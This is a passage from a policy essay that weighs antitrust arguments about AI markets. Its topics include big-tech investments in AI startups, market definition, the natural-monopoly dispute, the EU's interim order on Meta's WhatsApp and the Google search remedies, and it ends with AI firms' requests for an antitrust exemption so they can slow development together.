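Manne and his colleagues also argue that partnerships increase competition. A young AI company needs a lot of money and computing power quickly, and a large technology company has both. Owning a share of the young company also gives the investor a reason to build equipment or software that is useful only to that company, because the stake makes it harder for either side to exploit the other once the money is spent. They told the Justice Department that a leader such as OpenAI might welcome a decision that blocked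 a rival's funding.

This argument works well for Amazon and Anthropic, because Amazon's money helped an OpenAI competitor grow. It works less well for Microsoft's deals with Mistral and Inflection. Microsoft was already the main backer of OpenAI, the market leader, so these deals gave it an interest in two of OpenAI's rivals. The Inflection deal also left that company without most of its founders. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks Microsoft was hedging, since nobody knew which companies or parts of the industry would prove valuable. He counts 26 large funding rounds, across 18 companies, that Microsoft joined between July 2019 and December 2025.

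The CMA eventually took no action against any of the three deals. In May 2024 it decided that Microsoft's stake in Mistral didn't give Microsoft even "material influence", the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers. In September it found that it had no jurisdiction over Amazon's investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales and the two firms' combined market share were too small. That decision didn't address whether the deal was harmful.

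Manne and colleagues had written in their filing that hiring founders falls outside merger law. The CMA disagreed in its Inflection decision, also in September, and treated the hiring and the licence together as a merger. It still cleared the merger, the outcome the filing favoured, because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Authorities elsewhere also looked at the deal, and Barnett reports that none of the inquiries led to enforcement.

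In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The staff found that some agreements gave the cloud company a share of revenue, consultation rights and access to sensitive technical information. Developers also had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch and for rivals to get computing power, but didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Manne and colleagues had said they had seen no reports of exclusivity or other commitments that mattered for competition. The staff's findings weaken that claim but don't show that any deal did harm.

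Barnett defends the partnerships in more detail than Manne does. He starts from a classic objection to the idea that a monopolist can "leverage" its power into a second market. A company with a monopoly on cloud computing can already charge AI developers the most they will pay, so taking over the market for models would bring no extra monopoly profit. Barnett accepts an important exception, when a company cuts rivals off from something they need, such as computing power or a route to customers. A rival would then have to enter both markets at once.

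He doubts that Microsoft could do this through OpenAI. Microsoft began as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. It gave up exclusivity in January 2025 but kept a right of first refusal, which it gave up in October 2025. OpenAI has bought computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google and supplied its chatbot to Apple. Barnett says critics should also explain how OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money to enter so quickly.

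The end of exclusivity is good evidence that the partnership no longer shuts others out, but it's less clear why exclusivity ended. OpenAI had plenty of commercial reasons to want more suppliers. Regulators in London, Brussels and Washington had also begun examining the relationship in late 2023 and early 2024, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, during those inquiries. Some of the openness that Barnett cites against intervention may therefore be a response to the scrutiny he criticises.

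### Where an AI market begins and ends

A court or agency usually measures a company's power by its share of a market, so the result depends on which products it counts. It ordinarily decides this by testing whether enough customers would switch to something else if the price rose a little. Manne and colleagues argue that "AI" is far too broad a category for this. AI supply has several layers, including specialised chips, data, training methods and finished applications, and customers can run the software in the cloud or on their own machines. Each layer may contain several markets, and some of these markets extend beyond AI, since buyers also use the chips for video games and cryptocurrency.

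AI products also compete with things that aren't AI. Language models compete with human translators, writers and customer-service staff, and data-analysis systems compete with ordinary statistics. Suppose a company makes 60% of AI translation sales, and AI accounts for 10% of all spending on translation. The company's share is 60% if the market is AI translation and 6% if the market is all translation. An agency that chose the narrower market by mistake might conclude that the company is a monopolist even though customers have many alternatives.

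However, human work doesn't always limit an AI company's prices. If a human translator charges a hundred times as much as the software, a 10% rise in the software's price will send very few customers back to the human. AI can take most of its customers from an older service and then face little competition from it. The filing's own questions about switching costs and substitution would help an agency check for this, so the argument supports defining markets carefully rather than presuming that AI markets are broad.

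The filing calls for humility about markets that nobody understands well yet, but some of its own claims are less cautious. Manne and his co-authors say they can be "confident" that the Mistral deal won't affect competition in AI markets, and they cite ChatGPT's lead as evidence that competition is working. Both judgments require some idea of which products compete. The earlier texts estimated that ChatGPT had 60% "of the market", which the July filing changed to 60% of visits to online AI tools.

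### The natural-monopoly dispute

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman read the same industry very differently. In a January 2024 Politico article, which Manne and colleagues quote, they pointed out that the owners of the largest computing resources also dominate the development of models. Google and Meta had built their own, Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft had what they described as a 49% stake in OpenAI. In academic papers they argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. In symbols, where C is the cost of producing a quantity and Q₁ and Q₂ are the quantities two firms would produce,

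C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

AI seems to be a natural monopoly because training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little. Narechania gives another reason to expect one firm to dominate, which is that a model's users generate data that can improve it and attract more users. He and Sitaraman propose remedies such as regulating prices and products, financing competitors or creating a public alternative.

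Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of training matters only in relation to the size of the market. They use rough figures for ChatGPT of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to answer users' questions and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, one company could serve all these users for $6 billion, while two companies that each trained a model and split the users would spend $7 billion. A single company would be cheaper, but the extra $1 billion is modest and the revenue would cover both firms' costs. This assumes that competition doesn't push prices down so far that neither firm recovers its training costs. Goldstein and Salib think differences between products help prevent this, because some people prefer Claude and others ChatGPT. They acknowledge that the leading developers were losing money, which they attribute mainly to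 research and growth.

They also argue that companies can follow the leaders cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in two years. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. A leader can then charge high prices only for capabilities its rivals don't yet offer. OpenAI charged $10 per million units of input text for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, the more capable model that replaced it in 2025.

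Barnett also opposes intervention, but he disagrees with Goldstein and Salib about DeepSeek. He cites estimates that put its full development and infrastructure costs at about $500 million, and concludes that entry is still very expensive. Goldstein and Salib accept that their $5 million figure leaves out earlier research, but say that others can now copy the result without repeating that research. Their figure is the better guide to the cost of imitating a known model, and Barnett's is the better guide to the cost of building a company that can produce one. Barnett's policy case for partnerships depends on developers needing a rich backer, and they would need one less if entry were cheap.

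Goldstein and Salib reach Manne's conclusion about data with a newer argument. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress then depends on good problems and realistic practice environments, and user data becomes "to a first approximation, irrelevant." They say user data could matter again for work that is harder to simulate, such as an electrician's. This argument is better than the one from ChatGPT's early popularity because it explains why the data loop might be weak and doesn't depend on which company is ahead.

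Their reply covers only the market for general-purpose models. They deliberately leave out vertical integration, where one company operates in several layers, and they agree that chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated. Most of the article therefore doesn't answer Narechania and Sitaraman's point about who owns the computing power. Barnett notes that Nvidia, the leading chip supplier, faces competition from chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. Those chips make the market more competitive, but they also extend the reach of two companies that already sell cloud computing and develop models.

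Search results are another input that a few companies supply. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, Stucke (2026) discusses "grounding", in which a system fetches web pages and gives them to a model so that its answer doesn't rest on training data alone. A developer without its own web index has to get results from a company that has one, such as Google, Microsoft or Brave. Google also offers Gemini, so it has a reason to keep the best results for itself or sell them on poor terms. Diminishing returns to training data don't resolve this concern, because even a large store of old text doesn't cover recent events. Google's power here depends on how good the other indexes are and what their owners charge.

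### Incumbents as weak rivals and strong ones

Manne and Auer say that the incumbents' data gives them little advantage in AI, and also that the incumbents may be the best check on OpenAI. The February article says there is a case that "the most significant competition" for the leaders will come from the large platforms (the July filing leaves out "the most"), and it warns regulators not to count on other startups. If the incumbents are too badly placed to threaten competition, it's hard to see why holding them back would hurt consumers much.

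The two claims are consistent if the incumbents' strength comes from something other than data. The incumbents have cash, data centres, engineers and products that billions of people already use, and the filings list most of these among the reasons startups want partnerships. ICLE also concedes that the platforms' existing services could become an advantage once AI companies focus on making money and reaching more users. Google's recovery is consistent with this explanation.

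But many regulators worry about these same assets. The FTC comment that Manne and Auer quote as an example of alarm over data mentions computing power before training data. Showing that data matters little therefore removes only one reason to fear the incumbents. The effect of restricting incumbents also depends on how easily new firms can enter. If startups can enter without an incumbent's help, as OpenAI's early success seems to suggest, restrictions would remove only some of the competition. If startups need an incumbent's money and computing power, as the defence of partnerships assumes, restrictions could do a lot of damage, but the incumbents also have more power to decide which startups survive.

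## Whether acting early or acting late is harder to undo

An authority that isn't sure whether an incumbent will shut out AI startups can act now or wait for better evidence. Either choice may be a mistake, so it matters which one the authority could reverse.

The threshold formula can account for how hard each mistake is to undo. Suppose, with invented figures, that the authority will learn in two years whether some conduct is harmful, and that a mistake in either direction costs $10 million a year. If it can reverse either mistake then, each costs $20 million, and it should act now if the probability of harm is above 50%. If waiting would let the incumbent eliminate its rivals for a decade, the cost of mistakenly waiting rises to $100 million and the threshold falls to 20/120, or about 17%. If instead a mistaken restriction would last a decade because nobody repeals it, the threshold rises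 to 100/120, or about 83%.

### Rules that go out of date

One argument for waiting is that precise rules go out of date as technology changes, a point Manne took up from Ehrlich and Posner in 2020. Ex ante regulation, which imposes duties on a class of firms in advance, often relies on such rules. Its drafters have to guess which products and companies will matter.

The European Union adopted its Digital Markets Act in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT launched. The Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that run services on a fixed list, such as search engines and browsers. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a 2026 white paper, points out that these duties cover AI features inside a listed service but may not cover a standalone chatbot, however many people use it. Google's AI features in search therefore face duties that may not apply to ChatGPT.

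The Act's duties have remained more useful than its list. The European Commission is using an interoperability duty to try to give rival AI services access to the Android features that Google's own services use. So regulators can sometimes apply a broadly worded duty to a product that the drafters didn't foresee.

The think tank ITIF (2026) raises a different objection, that laws of this kind presume certain conduct is harmful without weighing its benefits, so they catch more harmful conduct but also produce more false positives. In a speech quoted in The Daily Economy's *Regulating Yesterday's Market*, Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that broad early rules can be especially damaging in young industries.

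In its white paper, ICLE says that late intervention may let harmful conduct become entrenched and that early intervention may distort a market that is still changing. It calls these risks "symmetrical", which departs from Manne's premise that false positives do more harm than false negatives. ICLE still recommends restraint, mainly because it thinks harm is unlikely while new firms keep entering and the leaders keep changing. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic, for example, fell from about 86% in the year to March 2025 to about 65% in January 2026.

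Case-by-case enforcement can learn from changes like these, but only as fast as cases arrive and finish.

### Meta's assistant in WhatsApp

European regulators have acted early against Meta. In July 2025 the Italian competition authority began investigating Meta for building its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, where users couldn't remove it. The authority suspected tying, and feared that Meta would use WhatsApp's large user base to gain share of the chatbot market and train its model on some of the resulting conversations.

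In October 2025 Meta introduced terms that barred companies from WhatsApp's business service if their main product was an AI assistant. The Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms in December, and Brazil's authority did the same in 2026. Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee.

The European Commission considered the fee too high for competitors to sustain. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access until June 2029 or the end of its investigation, which has no deadline (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted" (The Irish Times, 2026, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*). Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would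 get for free a service that many European businesses pay for.

The Commission published its full reasoning in October 2026, while the investigation was still open. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified keeping them out. The Commission thought Meta's conduct risked irreparable harm to the market for AI assistants.

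In a white paper published before the June order, ICLE accepts that the Italian case fits established law on tying. But it doubts that including Meta AI in WhatsApp would do much harm, because Meta AI had only about 0.2% of chatbot traffic in the year to March 2025 and still less than 1% in January 2026. ICLE wants authorities to ask whether rivals could offset Meta's advantage with better products or other ways of reaching users.

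Those figures are good evidence about preinstallation but weaker evidence about the ban on rivals. ICLE itself lists small assistants, such as Luzia and Zapia, that have no distribution channel of their own. Losing WhatsApp could put such a company out of business while hardly affecting ChatGPT. Whether consumers would suffer depends on how much competition the small assistants add, which traffic shares for Meta and OpenAI don't measure.

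The Commission's order is also easier to reverse than a statute. If Meta wins, it can charge rivals again, though it may never recover the fees it missed. But three years is a long time for a temporary measure in this industry, and by then companies may have built their businesses around free access.

### The case for acting before a market settles

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, warned against repeating the mistakes of Web 2.0, the period beginning in the mid-2000s when social networks and other online platforms expanded. A few platform companies became dominant before authorities responded.

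Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, share this concern. In *Too little, too late* (September 2026), they argued that slow enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets. Their alternative, described in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025), is a regulator that would set expectations for dominant companies, including fair access to data and computing power, and adjust those expectations as risks change. The regulator would look at competitive results and leave management methods to the companies.

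This proposal partly answers the objection that rules become outdated, because a regulator can revise an expectation faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But flexible expectations also leave a company less certain about what it may do, which could deter some of the useful conduct that Manne worries about losing.

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, adds that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals if the AI boom collapses. Authorities would struggle to unwind such mergers once the companies had combined staff and systems.

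The competition-law scholar Ioannis Lianos gives the most developed argument for early action in *Synthetic futures and competition law* (2025). Like Manne, he distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance, and agrees that authorities often can't put probabilities on outcomes. He sees this as a reason for precaution rather than the restraint Manne favors, and would have authorities act on credible evidence of a serious threat before there is proof of harm. He would accept more false positives to avoid false negatives, especially where the harm would be hard to reverse.

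Lianos thinks ordinary cost-benefit analysis works badly in markets with feedback loops, because they can change suddenly and permanently. An estimate based on typical outcomes may miss a small chance of very large harm. He doesn't recommend the same response everywhere:

- Where nobody can foresee the harmful outcomes, and containing them would be impossible or very expensive, an authority might prohibit the activity.
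- Where it knows the outcomes but not their probabilities, and can pick out the more dangerous types of conduct, it could make firms prove those types harmless and adjust its remedies in steps as it learns.
- Where it knows both, it can go case by case.

Pricing software is a useful test of this approach. In the mid-2010s, economists had only a few models and experiments suggesting that sellers' algorithms might learn to keep prices high without an agreement between people. Emilio Calvano and colleagues later found that algorithms in a simulated market consistently learned to do this, although Timo Klein noted that many such results were fragile or didn't reflect stable strategies. A study of German petrol stations found that widespread use of pricing algorithms could make collusion easier. Lianos reports that lawmakers acted while the science was unsettled. The later research makes their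 concern seem more reasonable, but it doesn't show that their laws helped.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle leads to paralysis, because it demands action on speculative evidence even when regulation costs a lot. Lianos replies that authorities should treat the benefits lost by intervening as one of the possible harms. This is sensible, but it brings him close to the error-cost framework, since the authority again has to compare two losses that it can't measure well. Either loss may be permanent, whether a startup closes after losing access to customers or a company abandons a product for fear of a rule.

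*Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a post on ICLE's blog Truth on the Market, replies to the advocates of early action. It describes AI as a contest that no large technology company has won, and criticises the EU, Italian and Brazilian cases as interventions based on fears about the future. It repeats Barnett's warning that authorities may suppress harmless or efficient practices before they have enough evidence to judge them. This argument is stronger against permanent rules than against temporary orders, which keep rivals in business while an authority gathers evidence.

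### Five years of the Google search case

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 for illegally maintaining a monopoly in online search, in part by paying Apple and other companies to make Google their default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. Earlier that year, Truth on the Market's *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case* (2025) had warned that a ban on default payments could be intrusive and do little for competition.

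Generative AI strongly influenced the decision. According to the California Lawyers Association, Mehta believed that the search market had been "frozen" for more than ten years but that chatbots now seriously threatened Google. He also thought AI was highly competitive. He refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini in Chrome, because other AI companies promote their own products in the same way and he would not "hobble Google's competitiveness". Wheeler and Baer recount that he compared predicting the market to looking into a crystal ball.

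Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that the Google case shows the limits of antitrust. While the court was considering remedies, AI disrupted Google's main business more than industry witnesses had expected a year earlier. AEI's *Antitrust Needs to Catch Up with the Pace of Technology* (2025) concludes that the law should generally let fast-moving markets solve market-power problems themselves.

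Wheeler and Baer draw the opposite lesson. They argue that the court addressed conduct from 2020 by relying on a technology that didn't exist that year, and did very little to keep AI competitive. Public Knowledge's *Google Search Remedies* predicts further delay. Rivals will get only a single snapshot of Google's search index, and the committee that oversees the order can't take direct action, so disputes may have to go back to court.

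The search market stayed frozen for a decade, so it is poor evidence that entry corrects monopoly quickly. It is consistent with Manne's more modest claim that correction comes eventually, but the threat came from chatbots rather than another search engine, and nobody could have known in 2010 when it would arrive. The case is also poor evidence that a court could have done better by acting sooner, because a judge who redesigned the market in 2021 would not have known about chatbots.

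Delay wasn't the only reason for the mild remedies. In a later case over Google's advertising technology, another judge also found an illegal monopoly and declined to order a breakup. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton told Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, that enforcers had failed to assemble the engineering evidence to answer Google's claim that separating its systems was nearly impossible. Manne had told AdExchanger that a breakup was much more likely in the advertising case than in the search case, but he correctly expected the judge to choose limits on conduct instead.

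Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute called the remedies cowardly in the same interview with Hendrix. He also thinks the lawsuits kept Google from making a series of disruptive acquisitions. If so, enforcement affected Google long before the courts ordered anything. Manne's worry about hidden losses applies too, because some of the deals Google never attempted might have been useful.

The FTC's case against Meta took about as long, and the agency lost. It sued in 2020 over Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A judge ruled in November 2025 that Meta had no illegal monopoly, because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. A commentary in the Oman Observer concludes that strong evidence can look weak when enforcers act too late. A defender of waiting can answer that TikTok is the sort of entrant Easterbrook expected. But TikTok's success can't show how much competition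 an independent Instagram would have provided before TikTok arrived.

### Harms that new competitors don't correct

ICLE also argues for restraint in AI regulation outside antitrust. In its 2025 filings to the White House science office, it called for "strategic forbearance", or deliberately holding back from regulating. Eric Fruits, Ben Sperry and Kristian Stout wrote the October filing, so it isn't evidence of Manne's own views.

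The error-cost formula applies to both antitrust and safety rules. A rule that delays a useful medical system is a false positive, and a failure to stop a dangerous product is a false negative. Easterbrook tolerated false negatives in antitrust mainly because high prices attract competitors who offer customers a better deal. That reason doesn't apply to safety, because an accident or a criminal's misuse of a model often hurts people who never bought the product and so can't punish the developer by switching to another one.

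Entry may even make this problem worse. Suppose a safety test costs $5 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm to strangers. Society gains from the test, but a developer that skips it can charge less than one that doesn't, so more competitors mean more pressure to skip it.

Liability can correct this by making developers pay for the harm they cause, and it lets courts learn from each case. It works best when victims can trace the harm and the company can afford to compensate them. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only about $10 million. It therefore has too little reason to be careful, and if the damage happens, a court can't recover the rest afterward. Insurance requirements or rules set in advance could reduce this problem.

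Herbert Hovenkamp reports in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (in his newsletter The Monopoly Problem, 2026) that Khan thinks existing law, the courts and the FTC can deal with dangerous AI products. He replies that if later enforcement were enough, it would be hard to see why so many organisations set standards in advance for buildings, electrical goods and medical devices.

Other parts of the case for restraint do apply outside antitrust. Safety rules can become outdated, the harm they cause may go unseen, and expensive requirements can keep small companies out of the market.

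### The request to slow down together

A developer that slows down alone for safety's sake may lose customers to faster rivals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown of AI development and for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate it. He said AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

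Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. He feared that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing with each other. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks.

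In a lawsuit filed that month, some customers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division have already illegally coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The companies fear a false positive, in which antitrust law stops them from cooperating to prevent a disaster, while Ferguson fears a false negative, in which the law permits a cartel that uses safety as its excuse. The usual error-cost presumption gives the companies little help, because even Easterbrook would readily condemn an agreement among rivals to restrict what they produce. The benefit the companies promise is mostly protection for the public, which antitrust courts don't ordinarily count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend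 a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

Hovenkamp doubts that courts would uphold a bare agreement to restrain innovation, though a grave enough threat might persuade them. He expects companies to choose the most profitable pace, which would probably be much slower than the best pace for society. He prefers a standard-setting organisation, in which companies, and sometimes governments, agree on technical requirements. Members could promise not to release a product that the organisation had found unsafe, and insurers could refuse to cover it.

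Courts usually examine standards bodies under the rule of reason and give their experts considerable freedom. In *Eliason*, for example, a court upheld construction standards for commercial refrigerators. But companies have abused safety standards. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes against plastic conduit without regard to its merits. The standards body later reversed its decision under threat of antitrust liability, and builders now use plastic conduit widely.

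The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published anonymous answers from a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One contributor preferred guidance because technology might make an exemption obsolete, and an agency can withdraw its guidance more easily than Congress can change a law.
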